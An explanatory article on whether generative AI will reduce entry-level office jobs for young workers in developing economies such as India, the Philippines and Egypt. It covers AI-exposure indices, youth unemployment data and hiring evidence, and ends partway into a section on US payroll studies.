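# Generative AI and entry-level jobs for young workers in developing economies

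## First office jobs in developing economies and the argument about AI

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, speech, images or computer code on request. The tasks it handles overlap with those that employers in India, the Philippines, Egypt and similar economies give to inexperienced young people with a school certificate or degree, such as answering customers' calls, fixing small software faults and entering invoices. Only a small minority of young workers hold such jobs, but the jobs matter because they come with a contract, a regular wage and some chance of promotion, and because families pay for years of schooling in the hope that their children will get them. Economists, governments and development agencies disagree about whether AI will close this route into work and how much harm that would cause.

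An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no work experience, and it usually includes training. A job ladder is a sequence of jobs, each providing the skills or work record needed for the next. A boy who sells phone credit at a bus stop also needed no experience to start, but he gets no training and the work doesn't lead to a better job. The argument about AI concerns the better first jobs, which offer a contract and a next step. The following description of a day in the lives of three imaginary but ordinary workers shows what these jobs involve.

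### Three working days

A call-centre agent in Manila starts her shift at nine in the evening because her callers live in the United States. She works for a contractor that runs customer service for a headphone company. This is business process outsourcing (BPO), in which companies contract out call handling, data entry, accounting and similar work, often to another country. When a man rings to ask for a refund, she checks his identity by order number and postcode, opens his account and looks up the rule, which allows refunds within thirty days. He is on day thirty-four, so she can refuse or ask her team leader for an exception. She then types a note on the call and takes the next one. The contractor taught her the product, the software and the script in her first weeks. The next promotion is to team leader, and some agents move sideways into training newcomers or scoring recorded calls.

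A junior programmer in Pune works in IT services, the business of writing, testing and maintaining software for other companies under contract. Indian employers call him a fresher, meaning a new graduate without work experience. Today he is fixing an insurer's claim form that rejects some valid dates. He spends the morning reading code that somebody else wrote years ago, changes four lines and sends them to a senior colleague, who returns them with two corrections. In the afternoon he clicks through the rest of the form to check that it still works, and writes up the change.

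The third worker is a clerk in Cairo who may never deal with a foreign customer. Clerical work means recording, checking, filing and passing on information. She works for a local medicine distributor, where she types the day's invoices into the accounts and matches them against delivery notes. When an invoice differs from its delivery note by two cartons, she phones the warehouse. Later she sends a standard reminder to a pharmacy that has not paid. If she learns why the accountant rejects some of her entries, she may become an assistant accountant.

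BPO and IT services are industries, defined by what the employer sells, while clerical work is an occupation, defined by what the worker does. A data-entry clerk at an outsourcing firm belongs to both categories, but the clerk in Cairo does not work in the outsourcing industry, so a count of outsourcing jobs leaves her out.

### What AI agents do in late 2026

An AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using other programs. In July 2026 OpenAI launched Presence, an agent that businesses can put on their phone lines (OpenAI, 2026). It follows nearly the same steps as the woman in Manila: it establishes what the caller wants, verifies the caller, looks up the account, applies the company's policy, takes an approved action, and passes the call to a person when the case goes beyond the rules. On OpenAI's own English-language support line, it resolves 75% of issues without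 human help.

The number of such calls is growing quickly. OpenAI (2026) reported in October that the platform of Retell AI, a firm that supplies voice agents to call centres, was carrying more than 100 million calls a month in September, up from 30 million early in the year. One customer, the electronics company Anker, uses the agents for first-line support in the United States and Britain, where they handle order tracking, warranty checks and troubleshooting and resolve 80.4% of cases. Many call centres in Manila also serve callers in those two countries.

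Companies' use of AI is more uneven than its capabilities. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026) describes a large British telecoms company that uses an AI agent only for selected calls about broadband faults, which are a small share of its total calls, and keeps human advisers available. Among the big firms that OpenAI presented as early users of Presence, the bank BBVA was still "exploring" voice support in Mexico, and SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese.

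For clerks and programmers, the nearest equivalent is a general model that can operate a computer. OpenAI announced one such model, *GPT-6 Astra*, in September 2026, and says it can fill in online forms, update customer records, and produce documents and spreadsheets to a company's own template. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work done through an ordinary computer screen. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests professional tasks, up from its predecessor's 18.1%. It appears more capable in software. Early testers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, placed it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Retell's programmers use it for the same task that took up the afternoon in Pune: when one of them changes a web page, the model opens the page, clicks through it, tries to break it and reports what went wrong.

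### How many young people, and how many jobs

In the World Bank report *The Global Jobs Challenge*, Chrimes, Kose and colleagues (2026) expect about 1.2 billion young people in emerging and developing economies to reach working age in the decade to 2035, the largest such group the world will probably ever see. Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026) break the total down by region in a shorter note with the same title. Just over 330 million will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, about 280 million each in South Asia and in East Asia and the Pacific, and 170 million in the Middle East and North Africa. The number of young people reaching working age peaked in the 1980s in East Asia and the Pacific, which includes the Philippines, and in 2021 in South Asia, which includes India. It is only now peaking in the Middle East and North Africa, which includes Egypt.

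The number of new jobs is much less certain, and the best-known estimate is misleading. In the World Bank's *How to create jobs for the world's 1.2 billion new workers*, the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, wrote that these economies were on course to generate only about 400 million jobs over the next 10 to 15 years, which implies a shortfall of 800 million. The report behind the figure doesn't support that conclusion. In it, Chrimes and colleagues extrapolate that in 2035 just over 400 million of the 1.2 billion would have work and about 300 million would not be in employment, education or training. The Center for Global Development's *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs* points out that the remaining 500 million or so would still be studying. For example, someone who turns 15 in 2034 is counted in the 1.2 billion but ought to be at school a year later.

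So 300 million is closer to the real shortfall, but it includes some people who will be out of the labour market because of illness or because custom keeps them at home. The 400 million with work include people on family farms and at street stalls, so that figure doesn't measure the number of good jobs. The World Bank's *What four charts reveal about the global jobs challenge* calls the extrapolation illustrative and acknowledges that finer estimates depend on assumptions about growth and hiring, which nobody can know so far ahead. It still holds that most of the 1.2 billion will eventually need jobs.

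Part of the shortage has nothing to do with AI. Chrimes, Kose and Stamm put potential growth in these economies (the rate they can sustain) at 6% a year in the 2000s and just over 4% in the 2020s. Growth also creates fewer jobs there than in rich countries. According to the Center for Global Development, one extra percentage point of output growth raises employment growth by about 0.2 points, half the rich-country rate. By a rough calculation, the slowdown alone therefore reduces employment growth by about 0.4 points a year, and any effect of AI would add to that.

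UN News' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026) gives estimates for 2025 from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Among people aged 15 to 24 who were working or looking for work, 67 million, or 12.4%, were unemployed. Of all people that age, 257 million, or 20%, were not in employment, education or training (NEET). The unemployment rate was at a two-decade low in 2023, and its latest rise is slight, from 12.3% in 2024 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World youth unemployment rate rose last year*. But the rate rose in 105 countries between 2023 and 2025 and fell in only 58.

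Unemployment figures include anyone who has no work and is looking for it, even students, while NEET figures include young people who are not in work, education or training, whether or not they are looking. Even if all 67 million unemployed young people had left education, at least 190 million others would be neither working, studying nor looking for work, and no unemployment rate includes them.

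Young people's job prospects also depend heavily on where they live. Youth unemployment is 26.2% in the Arab States and 22.6% in North Africa, the two highest regional rates in the world. In low-income countries, 27.9% of young people are not in employment, education or training (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). Nearly nine in ten young workers in poorer countries work informally, usually without a contract or social protection.

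### Why graduates are out of work more often

In many poorer countries, people with more education are more likely to be unemployed, the reverse of the general pattern in rich countries. The World Bank's *Will Generative AI make good jobs harder to find?* puts unemployment at more than a fifth among under-30s with post-secondary qualifications in low- and lower-middle-income countries, far above the rate for those with only basic schooling. Jacques (2026), in *Graduating into Uncertainty*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reports that 3.9% of all 15- to 24-year-olds in Thailand's labour force were unemployed last year, compared with 13.2% of those with post-secondary education. He also cites joblessness of about 36% in Bangladesh and 43% in Sri Lanka among the most educated young people.

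The usual explanation for higher unemployment among graduates starts with how employment is measured. By the international definition, one hour of paid work in a week makes a person employed, so a boy selling phone credit is employed even on a bad day. Where the state pays little or no unemployment benefit, people with little schooling and no savings cannot afford to wait for a good job. They take whatever work brings in money that week, so they hardly appear in the unemployment figures. Graduates more often have parents who can support them for a year or two, and they have more to gain by waiting.

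Suppose, for illustration, that informal work brings in 100 a month and a call-centre job 250. A graduate who refuses informal work for a year gives up 1,200. If she then gets the call-centre job, the extra 150 a month makes up the loss in eight months, and she is better off from then on. Waiting makes sense for her if she has a fair chance of getting the job and someone pays for her meals while she waits. A boy who left school at twelve has no reason to wait, because he cannot expect to get a call-centre job.

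This explains why graduates queue, but the length of the queue depends on the number of graduates and posts. Worldwide, college enrolment rose from 14% in 1990 to 42% in 2022, according to the World Bank. High-skill services such as finance, IT and professional work, where graduates hope to end up, employ 13 to 20% of workers in high-income countries and at most 4% in lower-middle- and low-income ones. Jacques also describes a mismatch between graduates' skills and firms' needs, which would leave some graduates waiting even when posts are open.

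A high rate of educated unemployment (joblessness among people with secondary or higher education) therefore does not mean that graduates are worse off than their less educated neighbours, many of whom work but earn very little. If office vacancies disappeared, the queue of graduates waiting for them would lengthen without any dismissals. The damage would appear in the statistics as graduates taking longer to find a first job.

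### The argument in five premises

The worry about AI and young workers usually arrives as one story. It is really a chain of five claims:

1. AI can do the tasks that make up young people's better first jobs.
2. Firms therefore hire fewer beginners.
3. Those jobs taught skills that later jobs require, so a generation that misses the jobs misses the training too.
4. Development strategies count on these jobs, and nothing of similar size replaces them.
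5. Educated young people without prospects destabilise politics.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, although the word "therefore" in premise 2 makes the second claim seem to follow from the first. AI might be able to do most of an agent's tasks while the call centre goes on hiring, because cheaper calls lead companies to offer more phone support, because customers insist on a person, or because large firms move as slowly as Virgin Media O2. Retell still hires, but its engineering team has not had to grow as fast as its business. A company in that position can hire far fewer people than it otherwise would have without anyone noticing a cut.

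If entry-level jobs taught few useful skills, the lost training might not matter much when firms hire fewer beginners. A customer service agent who has spent two years reading out refund rules may have earned a decent wage but learned nothing that another employer would pay for. Losing the wage would hurt, but lost income needs a different remedy from a lost first step in a career.

Even if the training is valuable, there may be too few of these jobs to base a national strategy on. The World Bank calculates that high-skill services provide no more than 3% of jobs even in India and the Philippines. Its economists Yan Liu and Christine Zhenwei Qiang still warn of "premature de-professionalization", in which the share of workers in these services peaks earlier, and at a lower level of national income, than it otherwise would. Chrimes and colleagues do not include outsourced office work among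 the five sectors they highlight as able to create jobs on a large scale, which are infrastructure and energy, farming and agribusiness, health, tourism, and manufacturing.

A country could lose its best hope of office jobs without political unrest, because disappointed graduates can emigrate, settle for informal work or keep living with their parents instead of protesting. Banga counts conflict and insecurity among the predictable results of too few jobs. In Nepal in 2025, young protesters whose grievances included unemployment brought down a prime minister, but unemployment may not have caused the protests.

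The later claims do not depend on the earlier ones either. Liu and Qiang describe a shortage of graduate jobs that was already a crisis before generative AI appeared. Educated young people could destabilise politics in a country where no one had lost a job to AI.

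## What AI exposure measures and how exposed young workers are

The first premise is that AI can do the tasks that make up young people's better first jobs. Economists test it by measuring exposure, the degree to which generative AI could technically do a job's tasks. An exposed job may disappear, change or continue much as before. The ILO and the World Bank both base their estimates for poorer countries on the same index, so a few choices by its makers affect nearly every figure in the debate.

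### How the ILO–NASK index works

The ILO published the index in 2025 with NASK, Poland's national research institute. They took nearly 30,000 tasks from the Polish government's classification of occupations and scored each from 0, meaning that generative AI can't do it, to 1, meaning that it can do all of it. The scores combine a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and an AI model's estimates. They then matched the tasks to the 436 detailed occupations in the International Standard Classification of Occupations.

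In an example with invented scores, the clerk in Cairo has four tasks: typing invoices into the accounts (0.8), matching them against delivery notes (0.7), sending payment reminders (0.8) and phoning the warehouse about missing cartons (0.5). The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean, is about 0.12, so all her tasks are fairly exposed. Her office manager writes reports (0.8), draws up schedules (0.6), settles quarrels between staff (0.1) and inspects the storeroom (0.1). His mean is 0.4 and his standard deviation about 0.31. AI could take over much of his paperwork, but a person would still have to settle quarrels.

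The index classifies each occupation by these two numbers. Occupations with low, even scores count as not exposed, and those with a low mean but a few exposed tasks count as minimally exposed. The rest fall into four gradients, from gradient 1 (low mean, uneven scores) to gradient 4 (highest mean, even scores). *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), an ILO working paper written with the World Bank, treats gradients 1 and 2 as augmentation exposure, where AI is more likely to help the worker, and gradients 3 and 4 as automation exposure, where it could replace the worker.

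The last step multiplies by employment. Here is an invented country with 1,000 workers:

| Occupation | Workers | Mean score | Standard deviation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 500 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Not exposed |
| Builder or cleaner | 290 | 0.12 | 0.06 | Not exposed |
| Shop assistant | 130 | 0.30 | 0.24 | Gradient 1 |
| Office manager | 30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Gradient 2 |
| Programmer | 20 | 0.58 | 0.20 | Gradient 3 |
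| Invoice clerk | 30 | 0.70 | 0.12 | Gradient 4 |

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 workers, 210 (21%) hold exposed jobs. Of these, 160 have augmentation exposure, most of them in shops, and 50 (5% of the workforce) have automation exposure. If 100 farmers became invoice clerks, automation exposure would triple to 15%, even though the software and the task scores had not changed. The standard index gives a clerk the same score in Bamako and Zurich, so its differences between countries come from differences in the jobs people hold.

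The scores are judgements. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief on such indices, warns that workers often misjudge what a technology can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity, and that AI models may overrate their own abilities. The scores also date from 2025, before agents such as OpenAI's Presence began answering companies' phones, so they may now be too low for some jobs.

Indices built in other ways mostly rank occupations similarly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) compares six recent measures and finds correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. The rankings diverge only when older measures are included. In the ILO's comparison of American occupations, Frey and Osborne's well-known 2017 scores correlate with wages at −0.56, so low-paid workers looked most at risk. Felten and colleagues' 2018 scores, which measure AI's overlap with human abilities, correlate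 with wages at +0.54. Experts consulted before generative AI had assumed that writing and analysis were safe from automation.

Research teams using different methods have found that office work is highly exposed. The share of a country's jobs that counts as exposed is much less certain, because it depends on the cutoff researchers choose.

### The IMF's index and where it draws the line

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses a different index. Its exposure scores come from Felten, Raj and Seamans, who linked progress in fields such as language modelling to abilities such as oral comprehension, then scored each American occupation by how much it needs those abilities. Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF added a score for complementarity, the extent to which a job's circumstances favour keeping a person in charge. This score is higher for jobs that involve face-to-face contact, responsibility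 for others, serious consequences for mistakes or long training.

The two scores are combined in one formula: adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θmin)), where θ is the occupation's complementarity and θmin is the lowest value of any occupation. If a judge and a telemarketer both have an exposure of 0.8, but the judge's complementarity is 0.5 above the minimum and the telemarketer's is only 0.1 above it, their adjusted exposures are 0.4 and 0.72. The judge's complementarity is higher because few societies would let AI sentence people, even if it can draft a judgment as well as a sales pitch.

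To separate help from replacement, the ILO looks at how much exposure to AI varies across a job's tasks, while the IMF looks at the setting in which the work is done. A lawyer who spends her whole day reading and writing could land in a high gradient of the ILO's index because her tasks are so alike, but the IMF's method would treat her as less at risk of replacement because she is responsible for the result. Neither approach measures what AI has done to such jobs. The IMF's also depends heavily on a guess about which responsibilities will still be reserved for people, and that guess could become wrong over time.

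Cazzaniga and colleagues at the IMF estimated in 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries are exposed to AI. The ILO's shares are far smaller, mostly because its cut-off is stricter; the two institutions do not disagree much about what AI can do. The IMF counts every occupation above the median score as exposed, which is half of all occupations, while the ILO's four gradients cover about a quarter. When the World Bank applied a median cut-off to the ILO–NASK scores, the exposed share came out close to the IMF's.

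### Rich and poor countries

Gmyrek and colleagues applied the ILO–NASK index to 135 countries that account for 67% of world employment. About 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. The share is 30% or more in the United States and France, and 10% or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Worldwide, about 17% of jobs have augmentation exposure, meaning AI might assist the worker, and 8% have automation exposure. Rich and poor countries differ mostly in automation exposure, because rich countries employ many more clerks and professionals. Augmentation exposure is spread more evenly, since every country has shopkeepers and drivers.

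The quality of the data varies by country. For about 50 countries the researchers had surveys of individual workers, some with detailed job codes. For the others they had only counts of workers in broad occupational groups, so they used average scores from a similar "donor" country, chosen for its mix of occupations, region, income, internet use and population. The surveys cover India, though with fairly broad job codes, but not Egypt or the Philippines. This matters most for the Philippines. One of the broad groups, customer services clerks, includes bank tellers and receptionists as well as call-centre agents. A borrowed average reflects the donor's mix of these jobs, and few countries have as many call-centre agents as the Philippines.

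The World Bank (2026) takes its estimates from the same index as the ILO, so its figures do not independently confirm the ILO's, though they are often presented that way. It estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed to automation, and that AI is more likely to assist another 16.2%. In high-income countries the shares are 14.2% and 18.7%, which add up to 32.9%, almost exactly what Gmyrek and colleagues found.

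In the foreword to the same *World Development Report*, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that less than a tenth of jobs in developing countries are susceptible to automation, compared with more than a third in high-income economies. The first figure is consistent with the 4.5% in the body of the report, but the second is more than double the report's 14.2%, and the foreword gives no method for it. A looser cut-off, like the IMF's median, would probably raise the high-income share a lot. But it should also change the shares of jobs that AI would assist, and the foreword's figure for those, "one out of every six", matches the report's 16.2%. "More than a third" may instead be close to the share of all exposed jobs in high-income economies, mislabelled as automation. The 4.5% and 14.2% figures are safer to quote because the report explains how it calculated them.

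### Young workers, women and graduates

Educated young people are overrepresented in the exposed jobs, so a national average of 4.5% understates their exposure.

Automation exposure varies most with age in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes Brazil, Mexico and Thailand. Gmyrek and colleagues find that 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 there have automation exposure, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. Their paper classes India, Egypt and the Philippines as lower-middle-income, so the 10.4% figure does not necessarily apply to them. In low-income countries, fewer than 3% of workers have automation exposure.

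Part of the age gap reflects schooling, since younger people have spent longer at school and hold more office jobs. The same researchers ran a statistical model on nearly 1.4 million workers from all income groups, comparing people of the same sex, education and sector. By my calculation from its coefficients, workers aged 56 to 65 have about 19% lower odds of holding an automation-exposed job, rather than an unexposed one, than workers aged 16 to 25. Workers aged 26 to 35 have 18% higher odds than the youngest group. These differences are much smaller than the gap between 10.4 and 4.3, though the two comparisons cover different sets of countries. Education has a far stronger effect than age. Workers with tertiary education have about three times the odds of those who stopped at secondary school.

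The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, by Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, reached a different result on age. Across 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, it found that age made hardly any difference to exposure in developing economies, and that older workers were the most exposed in wealthy ones. The two studies can both be right, because the World Bank study measures how far AI could perform a job, whether by helping or replacing the worker. In the model of Gmyrek and colleagues, augmentation exposure rises steadily with age while automation exposure falls after 35, so much of the age pattern cancels out when the two are added together. Automation exposure is the relevant measure for first jobs.

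The difference between women and men is clearer in richer countries than in poorer ones. About 17% of women in high-income countries work in jobs exposed to automation, compared with 11% of men. In upper-middle-income countries the shares are 10% and 6%. Women hold more of the clerical jobs. Manila Bulletin's *ILO: Filipino women's jobs face higher exposure to GenAI* (2026) describes a separate ILO brief in which women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries analysed. In the Philippines, more than 40% of women's jobs were exposed, though that figure includes jobs that AI may only assist.

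The gap in exposure between poor and rich countries is smallest among college graduates. Counting all four gradients, 32.5% of graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries. For the whole workforce, the shares are 15% and 32%. Graduates in Senegal or Uganda do roughly the same kind of work as graduates in France, but there are far fewer of them. Their families also tend to be better off. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households hold exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth.

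This makes the first premise stronger for graduates than the national averages suggest. The call-centre, software and clerical jobs that the argument is about are concentrated in highly exposed occupations.

### Workers without the internet

Because workers need internet access to use AI tools, Gmyrek and colleagues corrected their exposure estimates for access in 49 countries with 43% of world employment. They used the probability that each exposed job's holder is online to split exposure into connected and unconnected parts. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only 10% of the people who hold them have internet access, so 1.2% of workers are in jobs that are both exposed and connected. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers hold exposed jobs, and all of them are online.

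Internet access can differ widely between countries within the same occupation. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of those in Poland are online, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. A stock-tracking app could help shop assistants in Poland now but would reach almost none in Guinea-Bissau. Across the 49 countries, 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs with augmentation exposure, about 15%, have no internet access.

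Poor connections mostly don't protect workers in jobs that AI could automate, because people who type, file and answer enquiries generally do it on a connected computer. Among working college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% are in jobs exposed to automation, and 72% of those are already online. That comes to about 9.5% of all working graduates, compared with 1.2% of Mali's workers in jobs that are exposed in any way. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption sooner than the gains, and they warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI takes over office jobs before many have been created.

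These numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, 18 of the 50 countries, including India, had no survey data on internet access, so the researchers predicted it from each worker's age, schooling and job and from national figures such as electricity supply. Their model classified 83% of people correctly where they could check it. Second, the surveys mostly ask about a household's connection or a person's own use outside work. The answers are a fair guide to whether a shopkeeper could use a chatbot, but not to whether she could lose her job to one, because an employer needs only the office's connection to automate a task. With outsourced work, even that may be unnecessary, since a headphone company in California can hand its calls to a software agent without anyone in Manila going online. Bad connections therefore probably protect clerical workers less than even the corrected figures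 imply.

### The same job title, different work

The index assumes that an accountant in Accra does the same tasks as an accountant in Warsaw. Gmyrek and colleagues tested this assumption with two sets of surveys about what people do at work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs the Survey of Adult Skills in 39 middle- and high-income countries, and the researchers could use data from 31 of them. The World Bank's STEP programme covers towns and cities in 15 poorer countries. Respondents report, for example, how often they need at least 30 minutes to find a good solution to a problem.

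The researchers turned the answers into scores for computer use, routine manual work, dealing with people and non-routine analytical work (reading and problem-solving that follows no set procedure), each measured relative to American workers. They then estimated how exposure normally varies with these four scores across 46 countries, and used that relationship to predict each country's exposure from the work people reported doing. The adjusted figures rise much more steeply with national income than the standard scores do. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore move up. People in poorer countries do less analytical work and more routine or manual work than people with the same job title in richer countries, so the standard scores overstate what AI could change there.

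The weaknesses of this correction all tend to make exposure in poorer countries look too low. The STEP surveys date from 2012 to 2016, and computers have spread since. Many people also skipped questions, with an average of 38% not answering those about reading. The researchers therefore estimated the other task scores in STEP countries from a question that nearly everyone answered, about using a computer at work. This method assumes that a worker who rarely used a computer in 2013 did little analysis, which lowers her country's estimated exposure. Some of the drop for poorer countries may simply reflect how few offices had computers at the time.

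How much of the discount applies to first jobs depends on who the customer is. The agent in Manila handles refunds for an American company, under its rules and in its software, so her tasks are probably close to those of an agent in Ohio. The standard score is likely to be about right for her, and for the programmer in Pune working on an insurer's claim form. A lower score is more plausible for the clerk in Cairo, who works for a local firm and may spend more of the day on paper, stamps and phone calls. Even so, the correction lowers only the amount of analytical work assumed in a job, and the most exposed clerical jobs involve little of it. Gmyrek and colleagues find that jobs in gradient 4 consist largely of repetitive exchanges and set procedures in rich countries too.

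### The Philippines and India

The most quoted country figure in this debate comes from the ILO's 2026 brief on the Philippines. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) reports it as 27.2% of the workforce, or about 12.7 million workers, compared with between 21% and 22% in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* gives a slightly different share, 27.7%, but the same 12.7 million. These workers are often called "vulnerable", which is misleading because the figure includes everyone in the four exposure gradients, and most of them hold jobs that AI is more likely to assist than replace.

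The highest-risk category is much smaller, at 3.6% of Philippine jobs, or roughly 1.7 million people, according to Context.ph's *GenAI exposure puts Philippine jobs at risk*. That is less than half of the 3.5 million clerical workers whom Davao Today, also drawing on the ILO, describes as potentially affected. If the 3.6% covers only gradient 4, as seems likely, many clerical jobs must be in gradient 3, which also counts as automation exposure. Counting all 3.5 million clerical workers would bring the share to 7 or 8%. A reasonable estimate of the share of Philippine jobs that AI could largely take over is therefore about 4% to 8%, rather than 27%.

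The IMF's method would classify the same workers somewhat differently. Its complementarity score, which indicates how protected a job is from AI, is higher for work that involves in-person contact and responsibility for serious outcomes. A call-centre agent works by phone, handles matters such as refunds, and needs only a few weeks of training, so she would score low, as would a data-entry clerk. A Filipino nurse or school head would score much higher.

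For India, the closest guide is the average for lower-middle-income countries, where total exposure is 20% in the ILO's 2025 model. The World Bank puts automation exposure across all developing countries at 4.5%. India's own shares may well be lower, because more than four in ten Indian workers are in farming, where exposure is minimal. But India has about 600 million workers, so 4.5% would be 27 million people. That is far more than the Philippine total in any of the categories above, although India's percentage would be much lower.

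### Adoption, price, demand and seniority

These figures do not measure whether firms have bought the software. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Use was therefore 36 times as common in high-income countries, while exposure was only three times as high. The gap was smaller among businesses. In the Bank's surveys, 10% of firms in six developing countries, including India, Kenya and Mexico, used AI agents or automated workflows with AI, compared with 24% in the United States. ILO (2026) likewise describes adoption in South-East Asia as uneven across countries, sectors and occupations.

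The scores also don't compare the price of software with wages, which are low in these countries. Suppose software that does an invoice clerk's work costs 400 a month, including someone to check it. A firm that pays its clerk 3,000 would buy it, while a firm in Cairo that pays 250 would keep the clerk. An index gives both clerks the same score. But low wages may not protect workers for long. According to the World Bank, the price of processing a million tokens (fragments of words) with a model as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later.

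Growth in demand can offset automation's effect on jobs, even where firms adopt AI. For example, a contractor might have 100 agents who handle 10,000 calls a day. If AI halves the time an agent spends on each call, the contractor needs only 50 agents for the same calls. But if the lower cost leads its clients to offer phone support for 20,000 calls a day, it still needs all 100. A list of tasks doesn't show whether clients would do so.

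Jobs with low scores can disappear as well. The ILO's brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, whose work was never automated but disappeared when offices stopped using typewriters. The brief also describes indirect exposure, as when accountants who lose their jobs look for work in related occupations such as auditing or office administration and compete with the people already there. Beginners would face that competition first because they have no work record to match an accountant's.

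The index's most serious limitation for an argument about first jobs is that it scores occupations and ignores seniority. A software developer in their first month therefore has the same mean, spread and gradient as one with fifteen years' experience. The age gap in Gmyrek and colleagues' figures exists because younger people more often hold clerical and computing jobs, so it is not evidence that AI does a young clerk's work better than an older clerk's.

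There is good reason to suspect that a fresher is more exposed than an experienced colleague in the same occupation. Suppose that fixing small faults scores 0.8 for exposure and negotiating with clients scores 0.2. If the fresher spends 90% of his time on faults and the rest on clients, his personal score is 0.74. If his colleague spends 30% of her time on faults, her score is 0.38. The index would give both of them roughly the average, 0.56. But AI can also help less experienced people do harder work, as the World Bank points out, so the software that takes over fault-fixing might let the fresher start on tasks that used to wait until his third year. A firm could respond by hiring fewer freshers, or by hiring more of them and fewer experienced workers. Finding out which has happened requires records of whom firms hired, by age and experience, before and after the software arrived.

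## Does exposure lead to less hiring? Evidence across countries

A call centre that automates part of its work can respond in several ways, and news reports tend to call all of them job losses. Suppose a centre employs 1,000 agents. In a normal year 400 leave, so it hires 400 replacements, 300 of them beginners. Software then takes over a tenth of the calls, and the centre needs only 900 agents.

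The manager could lay off 100 agents and keep hiring 400 a year, or she could dismiss nobody and hire 300. In the second case, headcount falls by 10%, but gross hires (everyone hired in a period, including replacements for leavers) fall by 25%. If she still takes on the usual 100 experienced recruits, she hires 200 beginners instead of 300. She could also cut starting pay, charge clients less and win enough extra calls to keep all 1,000 agents busy. Sometimes the client makes the decision, by moving its calls to a centre in another country or to software at its own head office.

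Where many staff leave each year, the easiest way for firms to reduce staff numbers is to hire fewer people, which avoids severance pay and protests over dismissals. Part of the fall in hiring should be temporary. If the software improves no further, the centre has to replace about 360 leavers the following year, so its hiring is 10% below the old level, compared with 25% in the first year. If hiring keeps falling year after year, firms' need for staff must still be shrinking, either because the software is improving or for an unrelated reason.

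### Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs

To separate the effect of AI from unrelated causes, economists usually compare jobs that AI can largely do with jobs that it can't, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This is called a difference-in-differences design. Suppose employers in a city advertised 1,000 call-centre jobs and 1,000 electricians' jobs a month before the release, and 1,100 and 1,500 two years later. If call-centre advertisements had grown as fast as those for electricians, there would be 1,500, so the estimated effect is a fall of 27%, even though the number of call-centre advertisements rose.

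The economists behind the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) wrote the comparison as an equation, here with words in place of most symbols:

log(advertisements) = α + β × (after × exposure) + occupation effect + month effect + error

"After" is 1 for months following the release and 0 for earlier ones. The occupation effect removes permanent differences between occupations, such as clerks outnumbering judges, and the month effect removes whatever happened to all occupations at once. β then measures how much more slowly advertisements grew for each extra unit of exposure. If the data include employers, researchers can also add an effect for each firm in each month. This compares a programmer's job with an electrician's job in the same company, so a company's bad year isn't counted as an effect of AI.

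These comparisons are valid only if exposed and unexposed jobs would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Researchers can check whether they did so before November 2022, but not whether they would have continued to. Central banks raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which could have reduced hiring in exposed jobs even without ChatGPT, because software companies employ many people in those jobs and depend on low interest rates to fund projects that pay off years later. Many of these companies had also hired far more than usual during the pandemic, so part of the later fall in hiring was a return to normal.

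Trade policy can distort the comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs in either direction. A foreign tariff on clothing reduces job ads for sewing-machine operators, who are in the unexposed group, and so hides some of AI's effect. Uncertainty about trade rules may delay outsourcing contracts and make AI's effect look larger than it is. General slowdowns are even harder to rule out, because firms stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so beginners suffer first in almost any downturn.

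Comparing jobs within one firm deals with some of these problems but creates another for outsourcing. When an American client switches its calls to software, the contractor in Manila loses the contract, and its agents, trainers, guards and canteen staff may all lose their jobs. The estimate would then show little or no effect of AI, because the agents fared no worse than the guards in the same firm. This matters less in the United States, where most of the companies in such studies do their own work. In a country that relies partly on doing office work for other countries, the within-firm comparison could miss the largest effect.

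### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They found no general loss of jobs to AI. Employment in these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

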